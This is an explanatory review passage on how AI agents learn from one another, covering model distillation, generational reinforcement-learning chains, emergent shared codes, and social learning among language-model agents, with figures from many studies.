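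Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes talks in July at which Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. The officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into industry. In a 2024 project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

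Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The White House accepted in April that copying doesn't reproduce everything, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

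DeepSeek's own experiments show that a large effect is plausible. Training on only 800,000 samples lifted a 32-billion-weight model well above what reinforcement learning had achieved, and Anthropic's complaint concerns 20 times as many exchanges. But a company that receives only text can't use the most efficient kind of distillation, in which the rival's model scores the learner token by token. Reinforcement learning with automatic checking also raised the forerunner of R1 from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 with no teacher at that stage, though its base model could already have absorbed text from other models. Engineers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, to separate the two explanations.

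## Can generations of agents get further than one agent that trains as long?

Distillation lets a new model skip a search that its teacher has already done, but a company could instead use the computing needed to train the new model to train the teacher for longer. Similarly, in any chain of learners, scores that rise from one generation to the next don't show that passing on knowledge is worthwhile, because one agent with all of that experience might have done better.

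### The equal-experience test

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Jonathan Cook, Chris Lu and colleagues turned this objection into a test. If a chain has G generations and each learns for T steps, its last generation has to outscore a single agent that has learned for G × T steps:

R_T(generation G) > R_G×T(single agent).

Five generations of 100,000 steps each, for example, have to beat one agent that trains for 500,000.

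Cook and colleagues tested this with two kinds of lifetime. When agents accumulate knowledge in context, a lifetime is one episode of several trials at the same task. The agent's weights stay fixed, and it stores what it learns in its working memory, which starts empty. When agents accumulate knowledge in weights, a lifetime is a training run that starts from random weights. In both versions, agents can see what their predecessors do but earn reward only for doing the task well.

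There were three tasks:

- In Memory Sequence, an agent has to predict a hidden string of up to 24 digits. It gains a point for each right digit and loses one for each wrong digit.
- Goal Sequence adapts the Goal Cycle task from the previous experiments on emergent imitation. An agent on a 7-by-7 grid sees only the nine squares in front of it and has to visit goals in a hidden order. The order never repeats, so an agent that knows the beginning still has more to find.
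- In the travelling-salesperson task, an agent has to visit every city by the shortest route it can find, without seeing where some or all of the cities are.

### One generation, step by step

On Goal Sequence, a generation that learns in context goes through these steps:

1. Several agents start with empty memories. Each gets four trials of 30 steps in its own copy of the grid, and the goals and their order stay the same throughout.
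2. In trial k of K, counting from 0, an agent can see its predecessor at any given step with probability 1 − k/(K − 1). With four trials, that is 100%, 67%, 33% and finally 0%.
3. The simulation compares the agents' scores in the last trial, when they were on their own, and picks the best agent.
4. That agent becomes the predecessor for the next generation. Before each new trial, the simulation resets its memory to what it held when its own last trial began, so the newcomers watch it repeat that performance.

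Agents can do this only if they already know how to learn from others. Cook and colleagues therefore first train the weights on many random versions of the task, with an expert called an oracle in the predecessor's place. The oracle can see the whole task, including the hidden order, but the researchers corrupt some of this information so that the oracle makes mistakes.

Accumulation in weights needs no oracle. The previous generation is always visible when training starts, and its visibility fades to zero by the end.

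The chains did better than single agents on all three tasks:

| Task | In context | In weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Sequence | Beat single agents, and also the noisy oracles from training | After one generation of accumulation, beat an agent that trained for as long as five generations |
| Goal Sequence | Beat single agents by a clear margin | Beat an agent that trained for as long as four rounds of accumulation |
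| Travelling salesperson | Beat a single agent, with routes that got shorter over the generations | After two generations, beat an agent that trained for as long as five, then improved little |

The in-context result on the travelling-salesperson problem is the least convincing. The single agent used for comparison had practised only on short episodes, because one that practised on episodes as long as the whole chain of generations hardly learned anything.

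### When the teachers were too good

On Memory Sequence, agents that had trained with very accurate oracles were worse at accumulating knowledge. In behavioural cloning, by contrast, better demonstrations usually lead to better imitators.

Cook and colleagues attribute this to relying too much on others. Suppose an agent's predecessor has worked out the first eight digits of a string. An agent that always trained with a nearly perfect oracle can copy those eight, but has had little practice finding the ninth by itself. Oracles that were too random also did harm, because agents trained with them never learned to make use of a predecessor.

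The best level of accuracy was higher on Goal Sequence, but still not perfect. Copying is harder there because an agent has to find its predecessor and follow it. Even the successful agents usually did slightly worse in their last trial or two, when they had little or no help.

### Is it the teaching or the fresh start?

In theory, a chain of ideal learners can at best match a single ideal learner with the same total experience. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, start from a 2009 result by Beppu and Griffiths about learners that update their beliefs perfectly according to the laws of probability. If each learner passes on its beliefs in full, the last one believes exactly what a single learner would believe after seeing all the evidence. A chain can therefore outperform a single learner only if that learner makes poor use of its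 experience.

Neural networks often get stuck because what they learn early in training can influence them too much, and they may settle on a mediocre policy. Researchers call this primacy bias, and Cook and colleagues blame it for the poor results of the long training runs on Memory Sequence. A new network doesn't have this problem, so some of the chain's advantage might come from starting afresh.

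Starting afresh can't explain all of the improvement. A new agent that ignored its predecessor would have random weights and T steps of experience, just like a member of the first generation, and would do no better on average. Later generations must therefore be gaining something from their predecessors' behaviour, though they may also need fresh networks to build on what they see.

To find out how much the fresh start contributed, Cook and colleagues tried resetting the last two feed-forward layers of the network on Memory Sequence, which erases part of what it has learned. Resetting alone helped a single agent, but combining resets with generations gave higher scores than either method by itself. In the combined version, the second generation still started from scratch, and the resets came after that. The ordinary long run was therefore a weak baseline, since resets removed some of its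 disadvantage without any teacher. The extra gain from the combination is better evidence that learning from predecessors helps.

Selection may also have contributed. On Goal Sequence, the simulation chose the best predecessor, so newcomers did not have to work out whom to copy. Memory Sequence was harder in this respect because newcomers could see the whole previous generation. When agents learned in context, the simulation still ordered the predecessors by score, which gave newcomers a clue. When agents learned in weights, newcomers had to discover from their own rewards which predecessor was worth copying, and the chain of generations still outperformed the single agent.

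The budget also counts only one agent per generation. In the in-weights experiment on Memory Sequence, each generation had five agents, so five generations took 2.5 million steps in total, compared with 500,000 for one long run. A stricter test would train five agents separately for 500,000 steps each and keep the best.

### A ratchet with two positions

In Cox and Adams's one-neuron model, a learner that has settled on the easier of two hidden signals can't switch to the more useful one by training longer alone, but it can by learning from others. Cox and Adams see this as a simple version of the cultural ratchet, in which a population keeps each improvement and builds on it.

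The ratchet fails if all teachers have the same influence. A single pioneer with the useful signal switched to the easier one when placed among three agents that had it, and so did a pioneer among 99. The factor a(cos φ)ᵇ in the learning rate prevents this by giving more influence to teachers closer to the useful solution. With a = 2 and b = 3, one pioneer converted three others. Cox and Adams raised b to 5.5 to show one converting 99. A teacher with the exact solution doubles the learning rate at either setting, but for a teacher 45° away, the higher b lowers the multiplier from 0.71 to 0.30.

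Cox and Adams conclude that cumulative culture requires a mixture of individual and social learning, plus extra influence for agents with good solutions, and that accurate copying is not the main condition. But their model has only two solutions, so it can show only one improvement. Its agents also never die or start again. Cox and Adams acknowledge that three or more solutions would make the behaviour much richer.

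### Building the copying into training

The agents in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* find out for themselves how much to copy. Researchers at DeepMind had earlier written copying into the training objective. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a student to minimise

reinforcement-learning loss + λ × H(teacher, student).

H is the cross-entropy. Like the distillation loss, it grows as the student's action probabilities move away from the teacher's. The student chooses the actions, as in on-policy distillation. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts, and once λ has faded to zero, the student learns only from its own rewards.

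The researchers used 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds, including mazes and laser tag, with human performance set at 100. These were the average scores after 10 billion frames of experience:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Small network, no teacher | 39.7 |
| Large network, no teacher | 51.9 |
| Large network taught by the small one, λ fixed at 1 | 41.2 |
| The same, λ falling from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
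| The same, λ falling from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 50.3 |

The student never did much better than its teacher when λ was fixed. When λ faded quickly, the student outperformed both the teacher and the large network that had learned alone. But when imitation counted for more and faded more slowly, the student ended up slightly worse than it would have without a teacher.

These results don't pass the equal-experience test, because they leave out the teacher's training. With an automatically adjusted λ, the student reached a score of 50 after 5.3 billion frames, while the large network took 8.1 billion without a teacher. Adding the teacher's 10 billion frames brings the student's total to 15.3 billion, although the teacher's small network needs less computing per frame. Schmitt and colleagues were considering the common case where a trained agent already exists.

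Teachers can also help a student learn tasks that direct training fails to teach. In laser tag against one opponent, encounters were so rare that neither an agent training on all the tasks nor a specialist in that game learned to play. A specialist in the version with three opponents did learn, because it met opponents more often. A student with access to both specialists mastered both versions. The automatic adjustment soon cut the influence of the specialist that had failed to learn to zero.

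*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how DeepMind extended this method into a chain of five generations. The agents played a huge variety of games in a simulated 3D world called XLand. Each new generation learned partly by distillation from the previous generation's best agent. That agent also joined the pool of players that the new generation trained with. In one experiment with a similar set-up, the imitation term applied only during the first 4 billion of 20 billion steps.

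The first two generations earned reward mainly for exploring, and the next three for doing well in the games. As a percentage of the estimated best score that earlier agents could achieve, the median score rose from 79% after the second generation to 112% after the fifth. Because the training goal changed, we can't tell from this rise how much having generations helped.

In another experiment, which comes closer to the equal-experience test, the researchers let the fourth generation continue training while the fifth trained. The fifth overtook the fourth in the same amount of time, both on average and between the best agents of each. This is good evidence that starting a new generation can help more than training the old one for longer, but the experiment covers only one change of generation, and the fifth generation also had a new, stronger player to practise with.

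### Chains of language-model agents

A language-model agent usually works with fixed weights, so it doesn't have the primacy bias that training produces. It can still persist with a bad approach, and a fresh attempt might find a better one. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested this by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run beat the best of six separate two-hour attempts.

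Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, found that whether restarting helps depends on how soon a model first succeeds. Their agents wrote programs to control robots. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, the researchers compared one two-hour session with the best of three 40-minute attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash typically first succeeded after 21 and 36 minutes, and restarting raised their scores by 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points. The other three models needed about an hour or more, and restarting lowered their scores by 5 to 24 points.

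In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues found that inheriting a library of code and notes from earlier tasks raised success rates by an average of 12 points for models that succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without one, and by much less for weaker or stronger models. The comparison doesn't hold experience equal, because the library adds experience from other tasks. A library can also pass on mistakes. One agent wrote a program to detect whether an object was in the right place, and the program was wrong in 91% of the 699 later attempts that it counted as successes. Every later session inherited the mistaken assumption that the program worked. That run succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two others with the same set-up.

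In another kind of ratchet, models check one another's work before learning from it. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had four small language models solve maths problems, keep only the solutions that all the other models accepted, and train on those. Their average scores on four tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. Removing the checking lowered the population's average from 54.8 to 37.8, more than removing any other part of the method did. But the models continued from round to round instead of starting afresh, and Zhuang does not report testing a single model with as much experience as the whole population.

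*Language and Experience* (2025) used successive agents, each of which played a video game for two lives and then wrote advice for the next agent. Over ten generations, scores rose in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, with occasional setbacks in two of them. One cause of the setbacks was that a message might describe only one of two workable strategies, which sometimes steered later agents away from the other.

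*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared such chains with single agents that had the same amount of experience, and the chains did worse. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the chain, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The layout changed from life to life, so only general rules were worth passing on. Notes of that length could hold enough information, since every model came close to a perfect score when given 300-character notes written by the designer.

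All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life, and for the other two it did worse. The chains still kept improving, and they matched the single agent in worlds that a model could work out within two lives. They fell furthest behind in worlds that a model could only just learn.

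Prystawski and colleagues show that imperfect messages can hold back even ideal learners. In their simulation, each learner sees one random event, updates its estimate of the chances of three possible outcomes, and passes on a compressed version of its beliefs. When a message could carry less than about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first. With 7.5 to 10 bits, many chains improved for a while and then levelled off. Above 10 bits, they did almost as well as with perfect communication. Sending two or three bits was worse than sending none, because the next learner started from a distorted belief and needed more evidence to correct it.

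Liu also tested what causes the loss in chains of language models, by changing what each writer could read and what the next agent received. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in the last four lives, out of 5, in the ten worlds where its chain lost most:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Chain, each note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Chain, each note written from the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
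| Chain, full record passed on instead of a note | 4.29 |
| Single agent with eight lives | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as the new one received the full record. With GPT-6 Astra, the new agents scored slightly higher than the agent that had been there throughout, by 0.49 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, most of the loss came from writing each note from the one before. If a rule takes several lives to work out, the first agents see clues that they can't yet interpret and leave them out of their notes, so later agents have nothing to combine with their own clues. Asking the writers to record evidence or list open questions helped little. Letting them read the full record recovered 70% and 82% of the loss, respectively, without making the notes longer.

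## Can an agent learn by being told?

The notes in those chains of language models were useful because their writers and readers already shared a language. Agents without a shared language can still learn from demonstrations, but a demonstration shows only what an agent does in one place at one time.

### What a message can do that a demonstration can't

An experienced forager can show a novice what to do with the mushroom in front of them, but not with one that grows on the far side of a hill. General rules are also hard to demonstrate. If the forager walks past ten mushrooms with dark stalks, the novice can't tell whether the forager avoids dark stalks or has just eaten. The message "don't eat mushrooms with dark stalks" removes this ambiguity and also applies to mushrooms neither of them has seen. Messages can also combine familiar concepts into a new one. Someone who knows what horses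 and stripes look like can recognise a zebra on first sight after hearing that it is a horse with stripes.

Hutchins and Johnson (2009), in *Modeling the Emergence of Language as an Embodied Collective Cognitive Activity*, attribute this power partly to symbols. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, they distinguish three kinds of sign. An icon resembles what it stands for, and an index has a causal connection to it, as when a pointing finger directs attention to an object. Hutchins and Johnson consider icons and indices tied to the immediate situation. A symbol stands for something only by convention, so agents can use it to refer to things that are absent or abstract.

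To learn from a symbol, an agent has to know the convention and connect the symbol with its own experience. In the moon-and-tide simulation, each citizen had two extra networks that turned the symbols in an artifact into the patterns that a real moon and tide would have produced. The citizen then trained on these patterns as if it had observed them. Hutchins and Hazlehurst called this "vicarious experience". But they gave the citizens their language in advance, which left open how a population could develop one.

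### How a shared code can arise

They took up that question in a study published in 1995, which Hutchins and Hazlehurst, in *Auto-Organisation and Emergence of Shared Language Structure*, later compared with other models of how language begins. It had four agents and 12 scenes, each showing a phase of the moon. An agent was a network with four layers:

- 36 inputs, which received the scene;
- 4 inner units;
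- 4 "verbal" units, whose activity was the agent's signal to others;
- 36 outputs, on which the agent tried to redraw the scene.

All the weights were random at first. The simulation then repeated these steps thousands of times:

1. It picked a scene, a speaker and a listener at random, and showed both agents the scene.
2. Each agent produced a signal, which was a set of four numbers.
3. The listener's weights changed to bring its signal closer to the speaker's.
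4. The listener also redrew the scene from its own signal, and backpropagation changed its weights to make the drawing more accurate.

Steps 3 and 4 are both necessary. Without the drawing in step 4, the agents could agree perfectly by using one signal for everything. They came close to this at the start, when every scene produced roughly the same signal. Step 4 makes the signals differ, because an agent can't redraw 12 different scenes from the same four numbers. But step 4 alone would give each agent a code that the others didn't share.

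At first, the two corrections often changed a weight in opposite directions. Once two agents partly agreed on a signal, the corrections could reinforce each other. The more agents used a signal, the more often others had it as their target, so small chance agreements grew into a common code. In the end, each scene had its own signal, and all four agents used nearly the same signal for it. Their weights still differed, so agents can share a code without representing the world the same way internally.

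Mixing Memory's *Connectionism in Action* (2005), a blog post about the 1995 study, reports that when a new agent joined after the others had nearly agreed on a code, its effect depended on the size of the community. The newcomer had trouble learning a large community's code but did little damage to it, while in a small community it could disrupt the code so badly that the agents then struggled to agree on any. When agents were more likely to learn from signals that resembled their own, the community split into dialects.

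This model explains how agents can come to agree on names, but not how they use names to inform one another, because the listener always saw the scene too and learned nothing new from the signal. In a 1998 follow-up, the speaker's target was one of several objects on a grid, and the listener had to find it by following the speaker's gaze and signals. The agents developed some signals for objects and others for shifts of gaze, and combined them into sequences that described how the objects were arranged. An agent that practised finding objects alone did not develop such a system, since it had no need to coordinate with another agent.

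In Hutchins and Johnson's view, several models had produced structure in a set of symbols by 2009, but none had shown how the ability to use symbols arises. In the 1995 model, the researchers built in a separate channel for signals and had the agents imitate one another on it. The signals were also not fully arbitrary, because parts of them encoded visual features of the scenes.

### Toil and theft

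A shared code can save a learner a great deal of trial and error. Cangelosi and Harnad (2002) argue in *The adaptive advantage of symbolic theft over sensorimotor toil* that this is why language was so useful to our ancestors. They use "toil" to mean learning a category by trial and error with corrections, and "theft" to mean learning it from other agents' words.

They tested the idea with simulated foragers in a world of 400 squares and 40 mushrooms. A forager was supposed to eat mushrooms with spotted tops and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom had both features, the forager was supposed to eat it, mark the spot and return later, because more would grow there. Three other features were irrelevant. Each forager was a network that received the direction and features of the nearest mushroom, and sometimes the calls EAT, MARK and RETURN. It produced movements, actions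 and calls of its own.

All foragers spent the first half of their lives learning by toil when to eat and mark, and which calls went with these actions. In the second half they learned when to return. Toilers continued to learn from the mushrooms' features, while thieves received only calls. A thief could therefore learn that returning goes with the combination of EAT and MARK without working out which features mattered.

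The best thieves returned correctly to 54.7 mushrooms on average, and the best toilers to 44.1. Cangelosi and Harnad then put 50 thieves and 50 toilers in one population and let the 20 most successful foragers of each generation reproduce, and within ten generations only thieves remained.

The thieves had an easier task than real listeners do. Backpropagation still corrected their actions, so they didn't learn from words alone. Mushrooms were plentiful and each forager was tested by itself, so none had a reason to mislead a rival. The thieves also avoided the problem Rogers identified, where copiers spread until too few agents are searching. Every thief still learned to eat and mark on its own, and the rules never changed, so the supply of reliable knowledge didn't shrink as thieves took over.

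The experiment also left open whether a thief could recognise the right mushroom without hearing any calls, as a person can recognise a zebra from a description. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested this in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* with ten networks that processed simple images. The networks first learned by toil to name horses, turtles, stripes and spots. They then learned two new names from words alone. "Zebra" was paired with "horse" and "stripes", and the invented word "sportoise" with "turtle" and "spots". Finally, the researchers showed them their first pictures of a striped horse and a spotted turtle, without any words.

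Eight of the ten networks named each new animal correctly at least half the time. None of the ten control networks did so for both animals. The controls had learned the same combinations of words but skipped the stage that connected "horse" or "stripes" with images.

Cangelosi and colleagues give the overall success rates as 83% and 7%, but the second figure doesn't match their results for individual networks, which average about 36%. Six of the controls named the zebra correctly more than half the time, but none of those six ever named the sportoise. A network that answered "zebra" to everything would get the same result, so success with both animals is the fairer measure. By that measure, networks that had learned the basic words from images still did clearly better.

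The controls illustrate why an agent can't learn everything by theft. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. His *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (2002) concludes that at least some words must name categories that the learner has acquired by toil or already has in some other way, for example from birth. Descriptions can then build on those categories.

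### When one language model instructs another

Language models learn human languages in training, so they don't have to invent a code. They can use these languages to instruct one another, though philosophers can dispute whether words learned from text are grounded in Harnad's sense.

*Social Learning* (Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a practical problem in mind. Several people have labelled their text messages as spam or not spam, and a new user's phone should learn from their phones how to filter spam without seeing their private messages. In the experiments, teacher models had private examples of a task and wrote text for a student model that had none. The student learned only from what was in its context, and its weights never changed.

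The researchers compared two kinds of lesson. In one, a teacher read eight private examples and wrote general instructions. In the other, eight teachers used their private examples to make up new ones, and the student received a random selection. Teachers and student were all copies of PaLM 2-S, a Google model. These are the percentages the student got right:

| Task | No lesson | Instructions | Eight made-up examples | Eight real examples |
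|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage | 69.8 | 85.1 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 68.1 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.5 |
| School maths problems | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Spam detection | 14.2 | 92.9 | 86.5 | 96.0 |
| Spam detection, labels listed | 92.7 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 96.8 |
| Random Insertion, a word puzzle | 22.0 | 40.4 | 69.2 | 74.5 |

Both kinds of lesson usually helped, and made-up examples were often nearly as good as real ones. With 16 examples instead of eight, the researchers found no significant difference between made-up and real ones on four of the six tasks. The exceptions were the two versions of spam detection, perhaps because the teachers tended to make up too many harmless messages.

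The instructions failed completely in maths because an answer counted only if it followed four hash signs, and the teacher often didn't mention them, although its prompt had asked it to describe any special markings. Examples show the format automatically. They also show answers worked out step by step, which improves a model's accuracy in maths. Even with a human-written instruction, accuracy was only 15.6%.

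The spam results suggest that much of what the student learned was also the answer format. Listing the permitted labels without any lesson raised its score from 14.2% to 92.7%. Adding instructions or made-up examples then made little difference. In maths, some of the made-up solutions were wrong, but this apparently did no harm. Mohtashami and colleagues suspect that in such cases the student relied on abilities it already had and used the examples to learn what kind of answer to give. Their experiments show that models can explain a task to one another, but are weaker evidence that one model can teach another something it could not already do.

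The lessons also revealed a little of the private data. Teachers copied a private example word for word in fewer than 0.1% of cases. In a stricter test, Mohtashami and colleagues hid a secret, such as a four-digit code, in the teachers' data. After the lesson, they ranked the secret against 999 alternatives by how much probability the student's model assigned to each. The secret came first in 3% to 8% of runs. The researchers call this rate low, but it is at least 30 times the 0.1% expected by chance.

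### Learning to use a teacher

A teacher that writes one set of instructions and gets no reply never learns what it left out. In a conversation, the student can ask a question or try an answer, and the teacher can respond to the mistake. But language models tend to guess rather than ask when they lack information, and corrections don't always help them.

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained models to make better use of a teacher. Social meta-learning means learning how to learn from others, which psychologists believe children have to do. The agents in GoalCycle3D learned a similar skill in training, where they learned to watch an expert and remember its route.

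The student was Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, and usually another copy of the same model was the teacher. Training used 2,000 competition maths problems and worked like this:

1. The student receives a problem and tries to solve it.
2. The teacher, which has the correct answer, replies with feedback.
3. The student tries again or asks a question. The conversation ends when it solves the problem or has had four turns.
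4. The student earns a reward if it succeeded, and the reward counts for less if it needed more turns.

The student had eight conversations about each problem and was trained by reinforcement learning based on how the scores of those eight compared, as in DeepSeek's training of R1. The teacher's weights did not change.

The main baseline was a student trained by reinforcement learning to answer in a single turn. It produced 32 answers per problem so that both students had a similar amount of practice. On 500 new problems, the two did about equally well on their first attempt, but the student trained in conversations pulled further ahead as the conversation continued. It kept improving for up to ten turns, although its training conversations had never lasted longer than four.

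In this test, the teacher knew the answer, so it might have given too much away. A second test avoids this concern. The teacher revealed a maths problem one piece at a time, as a user might who leaves out important details, and gave no feedback on the student's answers. These are the percentages of problems that Gemma solved after different kinds of training:

| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece at a time |
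|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Single-turn training hardly helped when the problem came in pieces, while reinforcement learning on conversations added 7.2 percentage points. This gain is good evidence that the student had learned something general about conversation, because every problem in its training had been complete from the start. The student still did 24 points worse when the problem came in pieces than when it saw the whole problem at once.

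The skill also transferred between subjects. Students trained on maths made better use of feedback about their programs, and students trained on programming made better use of feedback in maths. The feedback on programs came from a teacher that could see test results. Cook and colleagues repeated their main experiments with an 8-billion-weight model from Alibaba. They tested only subjects in which a program can check the answer, so it is unclear how well the method would work for tasks like writing advice, where success is harder to score.

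The student was slow to learn to ask questions through reinforcement learning alone, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage. They replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions and trained it to imitate the resulting conversations. To write these questions, they temporarily showed the student's model the correct solution and had it ask for something that would help. After both stages, the student was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when it received a problem in pieces, and it made far fewer premature guesses.

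A more capable teacher gave more useful feedback during the tests, but training with one made little difference. A model can apparently learn to take advice from a teacher no more capable than itself, if the teacher has information the student lacks.

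## Do language-model agents do better when they can learn from one another?

Agents that work side by side usually have no assigned teacher. Each has its own task and has to decide whether its peers' results are worth considering. Experiments in 2026 had conflicting results on whether learning from peers helps. In one, small models gained little or nothing from seeing their peers' findings, while in another, one of the strongest models raised its score by half. Peers seem to help most when they have information that an agent lacks but can evaluate.

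### Ten agents and 25 arms

Jha and colleagues adapted the social-learning tournament for language models, using a bandit, which works like a row of slot machines. Each of its 25 arms gives a noisy reward around a fixed average that the agents don't know. Most arms give small rewards and a few give large ones. The best arm typically averages about 3.8, while an arm picked at random averages 1. Ten agents play for 100 rounds, each trying to maximise its own reward.

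In each round, an agent can see which arm one peer pulled in the previous round and the reward that peer received. The agent then pulls an arm itself. It has 4,096 tokens per round for everything, including deciding whether to observe, choosing a peer and choosing an arm. Unused tokens expire, and an agent that runs out before pulling an arm gets no reward that round. In the original tournament, observing always took one round, but here the number of tokens it uses depends on how long the model thinks about it.

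To make sure that there was something to gain from watching peers, Jha and colleagues first tested a simple algorithm that uses no language model. It pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which in its standard form is

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried this arm. After 100 pulls, an arm with two tries gets a bonus of 2.1 and one with 50 tries gets 0.4, so neglected arms get another chance. A social version of the algorithm first used a similar rule to choose between observing a particular peer and relying on itself. Over 100 rounds, each social agent earned about 26 more than a solo one, mainly because it found good arms sooner.

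### Social advantage at matched cost

Jha and colleagues measure the benefit of having peers as

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C),

where J(C) is the average reward per round that a population's agents are earning once the whole population has spent C tokens. The solo population has the same number of agents running the same model, but they can't observe one another. Suppose that after two million tokens the solo agents are earning 2.5 per round and the social agents 2.7. The social advantage at that cost is 0.2, even if the social agents later spend another million tokens and reach 3.0.

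Both populations can search in parallel, so a positive ΔJ(C) can't come simply from having more agents. Jha and colleagues also report reward per token over the whole run, but that figure can improve just because agents stop searching. These were the differences between social and solo populations:

| Model | Reward per round at matched cost | Total reward over 100 rounds | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
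| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 | −21% | −52% |

None of the three differences at matched cost was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall in reward per token was significant only for GPT-OSS. The other two models earned about as much reward with peers as without them but used more tokens.

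### Why good information did not help

The models copied good arms. When a GPT-OSS agent pulled a copied arm, it was better than the best arm the agent had found by itself in 93% of comparable cases. But the agents converged on the good arms they saw and stopped trying the rest, so the population explored far fewer arms than a solo population did. As in Rogers's model, copying helped the copier but left too few agents searching for better options.

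Qwen's social agents also sometimes used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to observe that they had none left for the pull. They completed a pull in 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for solo agents.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately. Reserving half the tokens for the pull raised the completion rate of Qwen's social agents by about 20 percentage points. They also tested forced search, blocking observation on a random 15% of turns and making the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS populations then used a wider variety of arms. Yet neither change made social agents reliably better than solo agents under the same rules. Forced search raised Ministral's reward by 1.03 per round in solo populations but only 0.33 in social ones, where agents also failed to complete a pull more often than without it.

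An agent therefore also has to weigh what it has copied against what it has found itself, and judge when to look further. The algorithm uses a formula to do this, while the language models had to do it without being given one.

### Sharing skill files

In their second experiment, Jha and colleagues let agents revise and exchange skill files. These are written instructions, so agents can improve them, which they can't do with an arm. Each task required an answer that satisfied several constraints, which a program could check. The experiment used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, with six populations of five agents in each condition.

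In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a file, test one again, copy the file a peer had just used, or leave its files unchanged. An automatic search program proposed the revisions and tested each on 100 practice tasks. The agent then chose a file and used it on a task. Jha and colleagues measured progress on 200 unseen tasks by the percentage of answers that satisfied every constraint.

Access to peers helped GLM improve sooner. Its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher averaged over the run, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS was no more accurate with peers, but it used a third fewer tokens for learning. Some of that saving came from the experiment's design, which required a test on 100 tasks for each revision but not for copying a file. At matched cost, the advantage from peers was 0.98 points for GLM and 0.14 for GPT-OSS, with standard errors of 0.85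 and 0.35, so neither model clearly benefited.

The timing of copying mattered more. GLM had copied in only 8% of rounds, mostly early ones, so early copying might have explained its faster start. To test this, Jha and colleagues gave each agent four observations, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the run. GLM agents with spread-out observations finished 2.4 points ahead of those that observed early and 3.0 points ahead of solo agents, because peers had time to produce something worth copying. But the researchers set the schedule, so the result doesn't show that GLM can choose good times to copy.

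A program that chose at random between revising a file and copying a peer used less than a quarter of the learning tokens that a search program working alone did, and its final accuracy was within about a point of the search program's. Choosing peers by their scores was not clearly better than choosing them at random, perhaps because copying had already made the peers' files and scores very similar.

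Agents did build on one another's work. At the end, 83% of the files in use by GPT-OSS agents and 57% of those in use by GLM agents had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. But each population's files came from very few starting points. On average, the five files in use in a GPT-OSS population descended from one first revision, and those in a GLM population from 2.3, compared with nearly five in solo populations. If the first revision leaves out a better approach, the agents that build on it may never find that approach.

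### A message board without instructions

In the bandit and skill-file experiments, agents could always see what a peer had used. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, studied whether agents would choose to share information. They tested 13 models in groups of five copies. Each agent had to learn eight hidden mathematical functions, each of which turned six numbers into one. Only three of the inputs mattered, but the agent didn't know which.

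An agent could choose eight inputs per function and see the outputs. It then wrote code to predict the outputs for 4,096 new inputs, and its score for the function was

1 / (1 + mean squared error).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always answering zero scores about 0.5. A score of 0.629 corresponds to an error of about 0.59, and 0.943 to an error of about 0.06.

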